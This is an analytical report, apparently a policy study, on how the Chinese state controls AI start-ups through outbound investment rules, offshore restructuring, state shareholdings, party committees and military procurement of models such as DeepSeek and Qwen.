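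On the ladder of control, the order counts as a refusal of permission, although it came four months after the sale. It would have counted as direction if officials had chosen the new owner or told Manus what to build next. A sale to Tencent would keep Manus under Chinese ownership, but Tencent also has commercial reasons to want a popular AI agent.

### The rules on outbound investment

The State Council approved a regulation on outbound investment on 17 April 2026, ten days before the Manus order, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment*. The government published it on 1 June, and it took effect on 1 July. The State Council had planned the regulation before Meta bought Manus at the end of 2025, since it was on the work plan for that year. Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* reports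 speculation that the Manus case added momentum, and notes that neither the regulation nor the official explanation mentions the case.

The regulation has 34 articles, and a full English version is misleadingly titled *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*. It covers companies, other organisations and individual residents in China who directly or indirectly acquire ownership, control or other rights in a foreign business (Article 2). They can do this by contributing money, assets or shares, or by providing loans or guarantees. Investments in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan follow the same rules unless other provisions apply (Article 32).

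A founder who transfers software to a new Singapore company in return for its shares therefore appears to be making an outbound investment. When the government published the regulation, it had not yet issued the detailed rules for individuals, so it was unclear how the regulation would treat such a founder.

Since 2014, most investors have only had to file a notice, but investments in sensitive countries or industries need approval. The new regulation keeps the existing procedures, which according to Geopolitechs are divided among several agencies.

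| Agency | What it examines |
|---|---|
| NDRC | The project, including whether the industry or destination is sensitive |
| MOFCOM | The investor and the ownership of the foreign business, and any export of controlled technology |
| State Administration of Foreign Exchange | The movement of money, mostly through checks by commercial banks |
| CAC | Transfers of data abroad |

Article 13 bars investors from exporting technology, services or related data that China prohibits from export, and requires them to get permission to export anything on the restricted list. It also forbids them from getting around these limits by sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, training them there or giving technical guidance across the border. A company could therefore break the rule if its engineers explained a controlled method to colleagues in Singapore, even if they transferred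 no files.

The article does not mention AI and applies only to technology that other rules already control. The regulation does not stop an engineer with ordinary programming skills from taking a job in a foreign office, although some leading researchers reportedly need separate approval to travel.

Article 15 provides for a security review of outbound investments that affect or may affect national security, and of any "transfer or disposal" of the related assets and rights. On a broad reading, this would let Beijing review a founder's creation of a foreign parent company and the later sale of that parent to a foreign buyer. The NDRC and MOFCOM lead the review jointly (Haynes Boone, *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation*, 2026).

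An investor who makes a prohibited investment and then ignores an order to stop pays a fine of between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the amount invested, or at most $1 million on a $100 million deal. The authorities can also confiscate the gains, force the investor to sell the shares and prohibit further investments abroad for up to three years (Articles 27 and 28). Losing the profits of a successful sale would matter far more to a founder than the fine.

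### How a Cayman parent controls a Chinese company

Many Chinese technology companies have had a foreign parent from the start, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are all registered in the Cayman Islands. China restricts foreign ownership of internet and telecommunications businesses, so founders who want foreign investors commonly use contracts in place of ownership:

1. The founders register a parent company in the Cayman Islands, and investors buy shares in it.
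2. The parent sets up a subsidiary in China.
3. A separate Chinese company, owned on paper by the founders or other Chinese citizens, holds the licences and runs the business.
4. Contracts between the two Chinese companies give the Cayman parent control of the business and a claim on its profits.

Lawyers call the company in the third step a variable interest entity, or VIE. "Red chip" is a broader term for a company with a foreign parent and a Chinese business, whether the parent controls the business through shares or contracts.

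The Chinese register alone would give a misleading picture of who owns Moonshot. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, owned about 79 per cent of the Chinese company in April 2026, but investors including Alibaba and Tencent had put $2.2 billion into the business offshore, according to a summary of Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026).

China has not banned these structures. But in March 2026 the securities regulator said it had told some red-chip companies to unwind them before listing, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. Caixin found that only 28 of the 470 listing applications filed in roughly the previous three years used a VIE, and that approvals for such companies had almost stopped. MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong with a Cayman parent as recently as January. The Decoder's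 *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures* links the regulator's warning partly to Meta's attempt to buy Manus.

### StepFun and Moonshot bring their ownership home

StepFun moved first, converting its main Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April 2026. The Shanghai company needs that form to sell its own shares in Hong Kong without a Cayman parent. Two people familiar with the move told Reuters that StepFun preferred a Chinese structure because much of its money came from the state. State investors need extra approvals to hold shares through a foreign company, and regulators had asked why a business with so much Chinese capital needed a foreign parent.

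StepFun had dismantled the old structure by 8 May, according to a single source quoted in *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026). The company was about to complete a funding round of almost $2.5 billion, with money from Chinese electronics companies including ZTE.

Moonshot was more reluctant and first asked for an exemption that would let it keep its structure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In May it told shareholders it would start taking the structure apart. This was harder than at StepFun because so many investors had bought shares offshore, and each might have to renegotiate its rights to sell them or get its money back. Caixin estimated that a full restructuring would take six to twelve months, plus time for official reviews.

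Reports differ on when Moonshot finished its overhaul. In September The Information wrote that the company had already gone through it before applying to list. But in November The Wall Street Journal reported that Moonshot was still closing its Cayman parent and moving investors' stakes to its main Chinese company, according to Sacra's *Moonshot AI*. The later report is more specific and probably more reliable. A third company, DeepRoute.ai, was considering the same change.

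These restructurings do not force foreign investors out, but they require a foreign buyer to acquire shares in the Chinese company directly. Under the red-chip structure, a buyer could take control by purchasing the Cayman parent from its shareholders, which left the Chinese company's share register unchanged. Chinese regulators could already review such indirect purchases under the 2021 measures, but they can more easily notice a direct purchase and stop it before it closes.

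### What can American investors still do?

American investors face limits from both governments. A US Treasury rule in force since January 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and certain AI systems. China's security review applies to investors from any foreign country and can cover shares bought on a stock exchange if the purchase affects national security. The June regulation also lets Chinese authorities retaliate if a foreign organisation endangers China's security or development interests, or discriminates against Chinese investors. They may restrict or prohibit its investments in China (Article 25).

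None of these rules is a general ban on American money. A fund that buys a small stake without influence over the company does not appear to need advance clearance under the categories Zhou describes, although the NDRC can also examine unreported deals. Western banks were helping to prepare Moonshot's planned $5 billion listing in September, according to Constantin in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (2026). Constantin argues that American export controls stopped chips but not capital, which is true, but the Treasury rule restricts some capital.

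A company that moves abroad to escape Chinese or American limits may end up subject to both. Morgan Lewis warns that each government's claim over such a company gives the other a reason to treat it as still Chinese. By insisting that Manus was a Chinese business, Beijing strengthened the case for applying American limits on Chinese AI to similar companies.

### Control over leaving, not over daily work

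All these measures govern what a company may move out of China or sell to foreigners, not which models its engineers train or how they use their computers. They belong on the permission step of the ladder, along with travel approval for researchers, and economic and financial regulators administer them. A company can avoid the pressure on Cayman structures for now if it does not want to list its shares. State shareholdings and MOFCOM's 2026 talks with developers about their models raise separate questions of control.

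Beijing presents the outbound rules as a way to help companies expand abroad safely. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) lists further opening of the economy, protection for Chinese investors and national security among their aims. Officials cite rising geopolitical risks in a Q&A that Geopolitechs translated, and say the old ministry-level rules were no longer enough. Zhou suggests that in the Manus case, Beijing feared losing agent technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and saw the company's move to Singapore as an attempt to evade its rules.

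Such a policy could encourage founders to leave China before they succeed. If regulators judge a company by where it developed its technology, moving after a successful launch offers little protection, and a founder who hopes to sell to an American company would do better to develop the technology abroad from the start. O'Melveny expects the Manus order to discourage cross-border AI deals, which would make starting in China less attractive to anyone planning such a sale.

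But a company that leaves early gives up easy access to Chinese engineers, customers and state-backed investors, and its founders may still face American suspicion. Staying can also be very lucrative. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion in December 2025 to about $50 billion in October 2026, even as it dismantled its Cayman structure, while Manus sold for little more than $2 billion. Moonshot is an exceptional success, though, so a founder whose best realistic hope is a sale to a larger company may not find its example persuasive.

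## How much do state investors own, and does it give them control?

State investors own minority stakes in several of China's leading AI start-ups, but there is little sign that the stakes let them decide anything. After its second funding round, DeepSeek is about 5 per cent state-owned, and nearly all of that stake reportedly carries no voting rights. The exception is the National AI Fund, a central government investment vehicle, which reportedly has voting rights but owns less than 0.5 per cent of the company. Government bodies own about 18 per cent of Moonshot's Chinese operating company, all through investment funds.

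The state can also gain a say in a company while owning almost none of it. A special management share, or golden share, is a small holding, often about 1 per cent, that carries a board seat or a veto. Communist Party committees operate inside private companies without owning any shares.

### Registered shares, look-through ownership and votes

A share register lists a company's direct shareholders. Look-through ownership is calculated by tracing each shareholder's stake through funds and partnerships to the investors who put up the money. Voting power can differ from both, because some shares carry more votes than others and a fund's manager normally votes on behalf of all its investors.

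Suppose a city government supplies a quarter of the money in a venture fund, and the fund owns 12 per cent of a start-up. The city's registered stake in the start-up is zero, because the register lists only the fund. Its look-through stake is 3 per cent (a quarter of 12), but it probably has no votes in the start-up.

The commercial data firm WireScreen traced the holdings in the five start-ups on 6 August 2026.

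| Developer | State bodies on the register | State look-through stake | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | National AI Fund, 0.28% | 0.28% | The founder, apart from the fund's votes |
| Moonshot AI | None | 18.1%, across 18 government bodies | No voting figure; the founder owns 51.8% |
| Zhipu | No separate figure | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders who act together own 30.2% |
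| StepFun | New register pending | No figure | No figure |
| MiniMax | No figure | No figure | The founder, with 72.1% of votes at listing |

WireScreen calculated Moonshot's 18.1 per cent by adding up eighteen look-through positions, so the number appears in no filing. DeepSeek's 0.28 per cent is easier to check because the fund is a direct shareholder. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that a Chinese financial journalist found the same percentage in a company database in July. Zhipu's 30.2 per cent comes from its listing prospectus. WireScreen describes Zhipu's 4.9 per cent in one place as printed in the prospectus and in another as its own calculation.

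The study does not cover the older internet platforms. At ByteDance and Alibaba, the best-known state holdings are special management shares in subsidiaries.

### State money in Moonshot, Zhipu and StepFun

Moonshot's register lists thirteen direct shareholders, including its founder, Tencent and several investment partnerships. WireScreen found that the national pension fund holds 7.4 per cent of the company through these partnerships, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7 per cent and the central government's body for supervising state enterprises 1.3 per cent. The city of Yangzhou has 1 per cent, and most of the other state investors have about half a per cent or less.

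These owners have little in common. The pension fund, which accounts for two-fifths of the government total, invests to earn returns for future pensioners. A city government may hope that the companies it finances will open offices in the city. To use the 18.1 per cent as one block, somebody in Beijing would have to coordinate eighteen bodies at several levels of government and then persuade the fund managers between them and Moonshot. The party could do that, but if it were willing to make that effort, it would not need the shares.

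The total also depends on what counts as the state. WireScreen records a further 4.5 per cent held by state enterprises, 3.6 per cent by government-backed venture funds and 1.8 per cent by state-linked insurers. It does not add these to the 18.1 per cent. If none of these holdings overlapped, the total would be 28 per cent.

All these percentages are for Moonshot's Chinese company during a reorganisation. Yang Zhilin's share fell from about 79 per cent in April to 51.8 per cent in August, probably because investors were moving their holdings from the Cayman parent to the Chinese company. The state's percentage may therefore have changed since August.

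Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department, and the university's 3.5 per cent stake partly reflects the technology's origins there. Tsinghua is a public university, and including its stake, state investors hold 8.4 per cent of the company.

State money was reportedly one reason StepFun dropped its offshore parent. StepFun may have more state money than any of the other four companies, but the amount is the hardest to measure. Shanghai state investment vehicles, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its funding round in January 2026. WireScreen's copy of the company's register predates StepFun's conversion in April and does not show these investors' stakes.

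### DeepSeek's first outside money

Until 2026, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek from its profits. DeepSeek began looking for outside investors in April, and by late May the press expected the state to lead the round. A 28 May headline on the financial site that later carried 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* named the "Big Fund" as lead investor, at a valuation of $45 billion before the new money. The Big Fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which mainly finances chipmakers.

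In the DeepSeek funding round that closed in June, Liang invested about 20 billion yuan of his own money out of a total of roughly 50 billion ($7.4 billion), making him the largest investor, according to unnamed sources cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Tencent invested 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL invested 5 billion. The state invested about 1 billion through the National AI Fund.

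When the state set up the National AI Fund in January 2025, the Big Fund's third phase supplied nearly all of the new fund's capital of about 60 billion yuan. The reports in May might therefore have identified the right group of state investors but greatly overstated its role. It is also possible that the Big Fund offered to lead and Liang declined, or that the two sides could not agree on terms. Nobody involved has publicly explained the change.

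The terms of DeepSeek's funding round come from a report in The Information based on two unnamed people. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) summarises the report in Chinese. Commercial investors had to invest through a partnership managed by Liang, without votes in DeepSeek. In return, they got privileged financial information and priority in later rounds. The National AI Fund invested directly and received votes.

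Accounts of the five-year ban on selling shares are less consistent, but it probably does not bind the fund. Some passages say the ban covers all investors, which would include the fund. The more detailed ones, including 陈's, name the fund as the only exception. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), 智东西's summary of The Information's later reporting, also applies the ban only to the other investors, and adds that it ends early if DeepSeek lists its shares. If DeepSeek goes public in China, though, company law will stop all existing shareholders, including the fund, from selling for at least a year.

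DeepSeek has never announced the round, but another company's filing provides a check on the size of the National AI Fund's stake. In July the luggage maker Anhui Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). That price values the whole company at 350.88 billion yuan, though Reuters cautioned that the valuation was only implied by one transaction. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the National AI Fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan, which at that valuation would buy 0.28 per cent, the same as the registered stake. Because the register, the reported payment and the filing agree, the size of the holding is one of the best-supported facts about state investment in DeepSeek, while the voting terms are known only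 from unnamed sources.

### The second round

DeepSeek raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion, between July and October. It doubled its target partway through because of the cost of chips. According to 智东西's summary, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, more than five times the price in most countries. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case investment in AI collapsed.

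The Information, which had obtained details of the deal, reported in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* that state investors supplied 27 per cent of this money, compared with 2 per cent in the first round. In November the public register confirmed many of the investors' names. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's percentage stake in Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership through which they invested. Chengyan owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, so multiplying the two percentages gives each investor's indirect stake.

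| State-linked investor | Share of the partnership | Indirect stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Citic Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Vehicle linked to China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC | 1.91% | 0.33% |
| Fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% |

Together these stakes come to about 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek. This figure treats every investor in the table as wholly state-owned. Several also have private shareholders, so counting only the state's share of each investor would give a lower total.

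The National AI Fund is not in the partnership, but it reportedly invested another 1 billion yuan, and the registry figures support this. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum used to calculate each owner's percentage, rose by 3.471 million yuan, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). The partnership took 3.439 million of that, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), which leaves about 32,000 yuan. At the price Tencent reportedly paid, that remainder would have cost 0.98 billion yuan, which is also what the fund paid in the first round.

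If the fund was the buyer, it now owns about 0.39 per cent of DeepSeek, and state investors as a whole own about 5 per cent. The 0.28 per cent in WireScreen's August study was accurate then but is now far too low as a measure of state ownership.

### Do China Mobile and China Telecom have votes?

The second-round investors got no votes, according to 郑, who does not name a source. The register supports this, because China Mobile and China Telecom are not shareholders of DeepSeek at all. They are partners in Chengyan, and Liang controls how Chengyan votes:

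1. Investors become limited partners in Chengyan, which under Chinese law means that they supply money but do not manage the partnership.
2. Chengyan owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek's operating company.
3. A second company, Hangzhou Chengce, is the managing partner. It runs Chengyan although it supplied only 0.0001 per cent of the capital.
4. Liang owns 99 per cent of Chengce.

Chengce also manages the partnership for first-round investors (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*). On the reported terms, Liang and the entities he controls therefore cast more than 99 per cent of the votes in DeepSeek.

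The investors may have private agreements that let them block certain acts, such as a sale of the company, but the partnership contracts are not public. IT之家 puts Liang's direct and indirect stake at about 67.42 per cent after the second round. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to change a company's charter, merge it or dissolve it. Liang would just pass that threshold alone, even if every investor could vote in proportion to its stake.

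State investors seem to have had no special bargaining power. People close to the deal told 杨 that some investors asked for better terms and were told there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure. DeepSeek also vetted the people behind each fund and turned away at least one would-be investor.

### Special management shares

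A 2013 Communist Party plan proposed special management shares for state media companies that were becoming commercial businesses, so that the state could bring in other investors while keeping a say over content. Regulators later applied the idea to private internet companies.

The best-known case is ByteDance. In April 2021 a company owned by three state entities bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing. One of the three was a fund backed by the CAC, the internet regulator. The state-owned company appointed an official, Wu Shugang, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. According to press accounts of the subsidiary's charter, Wu could vote on business strategy, investments and senior appointments, and had a say in who ran content review. ByteDance said the subsidiary held licences for some of ByteDance's Chinese video and news services and had no role in TikTok.

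In January 2023, an investment vehicle linked to the same fund bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. The Financial Times reported the purchase and linked it to Beijing's wish to control online content. Alibaba's Qwen models belong to its cloud business, so a director of that subsidiary would have no formal authority over them.

Both precedents show that a 1 per cent stake can give the state far more influence than a holding of that size normally would, if the company's charter attaches special rights to it. But the state bought those stakes in licensed media businesses, where it already had strong legal powers over content. The ByteDance stake is not known to cover the teams that train Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot.

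Like a special management share, the National AI Fund's stake in DeepSeek is a tiny state holding with rights that other investors lack, but no report says that it carries a veto or the power to choose a director. IT之家's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), another summary of the June report, says that investors did not expect board seats and calls the fund the only exception to the terms. It then lists the fund's advantages as direct ownership, votes and freedom from the lock-up, but not a board seat. A charter can give a small shareholder extra rights, and DeepSeek's is not public, so a special management share remains possible but unproven.

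The fund's ordinary votes would be almost useless, since Liang can outvote it on everything, but its access to information may be more useful. In a Chinese limited liability company, a direct shareholder of any size can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and board resolutions, and ask to inspect the accounts. China Mobile has no such right at DeepSeek, because the partnership is the direct shareholder. The fund may lose part of this access when DeepSeek converts to a joint-stock company to list its shares, since only shareholders with at least 3 per cent can then demand to see the account books.

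### Party committees

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever there are at least three full party members. Chinese company law requires companies to support the organisations their staff set up under this rule, so large technology companies routinely have party committees.

A party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses and decides major matters, and the same person often serves as party secretary and chairman. In a private company, the party constitution gives the committee a vaguer role: it guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, leads the trade union, and promotes the company's "healthy development". It has no formal right to appoint the chief executive or veto a product.

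| Channel | What it can veto | Whom it can appoint | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in a partnership run by the founder | Nothing known | Nobody known | Financial information given to investors |
| Small direct stake with ordinary votes | Nothing on its own | Nobody known | Minutes, board resolutions and accounts |
| Special management share | Matters named in the charter, often content | Usually one director | Whatever the board sees |
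| Party committee in a private company | Nothing formally | Its own party officers | Whatever its members see at work |

A party committee can still matter if its secretary is a senior executive or if the founder treats its advice as the party's wishes. The committee also gives officials a contact inside the company who already owes the party obedience. In April 2018, regulators shut down a popular ByteDance joke app, and the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, responded by apologising publicly and promising to strengthen party work in the company.

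Few of the industry's leaders are known party members. Of the 52 people in a February 2025 list of China's AI elite that WireScreen analysed, seven belonged to the party. The seven were officials, heads of laboratories and one chief executive. These figures are weak evidence about companies' party committees, since a company whose founder is not a member can have hundreds of members on its staff. But they suggest that most founders, unlike the heads of state enterprises, do not answer to the party through its membership rules.

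### A lever of command, or industrial finance?

The state may be buying these stakes so that it can give companies orders. The best evidence is how DeepSeek treated the National AI Fund. Tencent invested ten times as much as the fund in the first round but got no votes. The fund's first billion was only about 2 per cent of the round, so DeepSeek hardly needed the money. The fund must have wanted something other than a large stake, or Liang must have wanted the fund as an investor. Its investment could let officials see into the company's affairs. It could also protect DeepSeek by showing other parts of the government that the centre approves of the company.

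The state may instead be financing an industry it wants to succeed, on terms the founders set. This reading fits the second round better. State companies put in billions of yuan through a partnership that gave them no say, while an investor that could not accept the structure had to stay out. Many of the investors also had commercial reasons to take part. China Mobile and China Telecom, for example, sell cloud services to businesses and could offer them DeepSeek's models. 杨 reports that a large share of investors also wanted to support Chinese AI.

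A financial motive explains most of the state's investment in DeepSeek better than a wish for control does. An investor can control a company by threatening to withhold money, but investors wanted more DeepSeek shares than were available, so Liang could probably have replaced the state's 27 per cent with private money. A financial motive is a weaker explanation for the National AI Fund's direct stake. The fund's known rights let it monitor the company, but there is no evidence that they let it approve or direct the company's decisions.

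Financial leverage is more likely at StepFun, which has relied on Shanghai's state investors and has fewer private investors competing to replace them. This would make it harder for the company to refuse a request. Its known state investors are local government vehicles and an insurer. None of the state investors identified in the five start-ups is an intelligence agency or part of the armed forces.

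No dispute between a state investor and a leading developer's founder has become public, so we cannot tell from shareholdings how much the state would get its way in one. DeepSeek's planned listing on Shanghai's STAR Market should at least clarify investors' formal rights in that company. According to 刘, DeepSeek reportedly aims to file its prospectus by the end of 2026, which would have to disclose who controls the company and whether any shareholder has special voting rights.

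## Must the developers work for the military?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use an AI developer's models without owning shares in the company. In purchase notices, the PLA requests DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM and models from MiniMax by name, and contractors can download many of these for free. No published order is known to require the developers to do military work in peacetime, although several laws would help the authorities demand it. The most specific evidence of direct contact is a congressional report that people linked to a military cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times.

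### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology, firms and staff available to the armed forces, and vice versa. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces its origins to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007. Xi Jinping made the policy a national strategy in 2015 and put more emphasis on getting civilian companies and universities to strengthen the armed forces. In 2017 the party set up a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, with Xi as chairman.

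The commission sets priorities for the party, the government and the army. Three other bodies do much of the practical work:

- The Central Military Commission, through its equipment department, oversees weapons purchasing.
- The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), which belongs to the industry ministry, MIIT, plans and licenses arms production.
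- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises the large state enterprises, including the arms makers.

The policy is meant to reduce the PLA's reliance on a few state conglomerates. They supplied nearly everything it bought and faced little competition, while the best computing and electronics companies grew up outside the defence sector. Beijing has opened more military contracts to private bidders. Universities and arms makers sign research agreements and share laboratories, and officials try to align civilian and military technical standards so that a part made for one market also works in the other. Registered military suppliers can receive subsidies, and some also get a place in a special industrial park, like the one in Beijing that houses Magicode, which sells AI-based combat simulations.

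Most of these tools make military business easier or more profitable but do not force anyone to take it. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public. McFaul and colleagues could not establish why, but they think the goals are unchanged.

### Three laws and the word "mandate"

Military-civil fusion is a national strategy whose goals officials have to pursue. American critics often describe it as a mandate on Chinese companies too, but a company has a legal duty to help the armed forces only if a law requires it or an agency orders it. Three laws come closest to creating such a duty.

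| Law | What a company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and keep it secret | At any time |
| National Defence Law (revised 2020) | Meet the required standard on any defence contract it accepts, and assist military activities in general | At any time |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | Carry out mobilisation tasks and hand over equipment or premises | Mainly after the state orders a mobilisation |

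The National Intelligence Law has the widest wording. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work "in accordance with law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request their help. Those agencies include military intelligence, the Ministry of State Security and the police. A person who obstructs them faces up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

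It is unclear how much an agency could ask of an AI developer under this law. The law contains no list of permitted requests, so on a broad reading an agency could demand anything useful for intelligence, even a custom model. On a narrow reading, "in accordance with law" limits agencies to the powers that other laws give them. The law easily covers a request for a user's chat records, but it is a poor fit for a request to spend six months building a targeting system for drones, which is weapons development, not intelligence work. The narrow reading may still be little use to a founder who remembers what happened to Ant Group and is unwilling to challenge a request in court. The duty of secrecy would also make it hard for the public to learn of a dispute.

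The National Defence Law deals with military work more directly, but its firmest duty applies only to companies that accept a defence research task or a military order. They must deliver what the army specified, though the provision does not oblige them to accept the work. The law also requires organisations to assist the armed forces' training and operations, a duty so general that it is hard to say how a software company would break it.

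The mobilisation law gives the state much stronger powers. If China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, the standing committee of the legislature can order a general or partial mobilisation. In an emergency, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act first. Local governments may then requisition civilian facilities and equipment, presumably including data centres. The state may also assign most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55 to defence support duties. In a war over Taiwan, the army could therefore legally use a developer's computers and engineers. China has not declared a national mobilisation since the law took effect in 2010.

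"Mandate" therefore fairly describes what the state could impose in wartime, but overstates what the published rules require now. There could still be a secret order, since an agency that told a developer to build something for the army would almost certainly classify the instruction.

### Who wins the army's AI contracts?

The PLA publishes some of its contracts, and McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used them to study who sells AI to the PLA. They used keyword searches and a language model to select 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. They counted contracts for drones, simulators and logistics systems as AI-related if the contracts supported AI or autonomy, so the sample includes many contracts unrelated to chatbots.

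In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. They divided the 338 into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

| Type of supplier | Number | Contracts won | Total known value | Average value |
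|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average value and the share of contracts with no published price. On these figures, the nontraditional vendors won just under half of the contracts that went to repeat suppliers, but only about a quarter of the money. Their share of the whole sample is unknown because the researchers did not classify organisations that won only one contract.

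The biggest individual suppliers were still the traditional ones. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system and one for decision-support software. Sichuan Tengden supplied the PLA Rocket Force with the TB-001 combat drone, in one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector selling the PLA a complete weapon system.

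Most of these companies seem to have wanted the work. At least 3,789 organisations bid for a contract, and McFaul and colleagues point out that an army contract can bring better margins than civilian sales and lead to later contracts that are not open to public bidding.

None of the nine leading developers is among the suppliers the study profiles. Only five of the 338 repeat suppliers were headquartered in Zhejiang, the home province of Alibaba and DeepSeek. Tsinghua University, where Zhipu originated, won seven contracts, including one for a prototype that models the behaviour of cooperating AI agents. But a contract with the university does not necessarily involve Zhipu.

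The study cannot show that the leading developers stay out of military work. It covers only public notices, and a sensitive project with a top developer would more likely be classified. The contracts with a published price totaled $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military spending. The sample also ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

### DeepSeek in army and police tenders

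By 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was asking for DeepSeek by name. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, Cheung and Lau (2025) searched a PLA procurement platform and found dozens of documents (they give no exact number) from the previous six months in which the army requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. The platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so DeepSeek accounts for very little of the army's purchasing.

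Private companies won most of the contracts to build these tools. Cheung and Lau describe one winner in detail, Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a hardware company with clearance for classified projects. It builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors and AI chips. In their account, companies like this one do the army's work and use DeepSeek's models as a component.

Cheung and Lau also draw on papers by military researchers, which mostly discuss what DeepSeek could do. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology suggest using it to combine radar, satellite and drone data in electronic warfare. Others warn of unstable answers, including overaggressive choices of target. The papers are not always technically reliable. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, researchers at an army artillery academy recommend DeepSeek's V3 for small drones because it is more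 compact than R1. But the two models are the same size, since DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3.

Chinese police forces are testing DeepSeek on surveillance video and case files. Most of these projects are pilots, and officers mainly use the model to draft documents.

More recent notices name other developers too. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, both chaired by Republicans, published a joint report on Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of the military notices the committees found.

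| Date | Models | What the army wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
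| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Simulated attacks on a cyber training range |

These notices are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of use. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

### Why using an open model does not implicate its developer

An army contractor can build a system on DeepSeek without contacting DeepSeek:

1. The contractor downloads the weights from a public website.
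2. It installs them on servers in an army building.
3. It trains the model further on army documents, or connects it to army databases.
4. Soldiers use the system on a closed network.

DeepSeek gets no payment, never sees the soldiers' questions, and may not know the system exists. The May 2026 notice called for this kind of offline installation.

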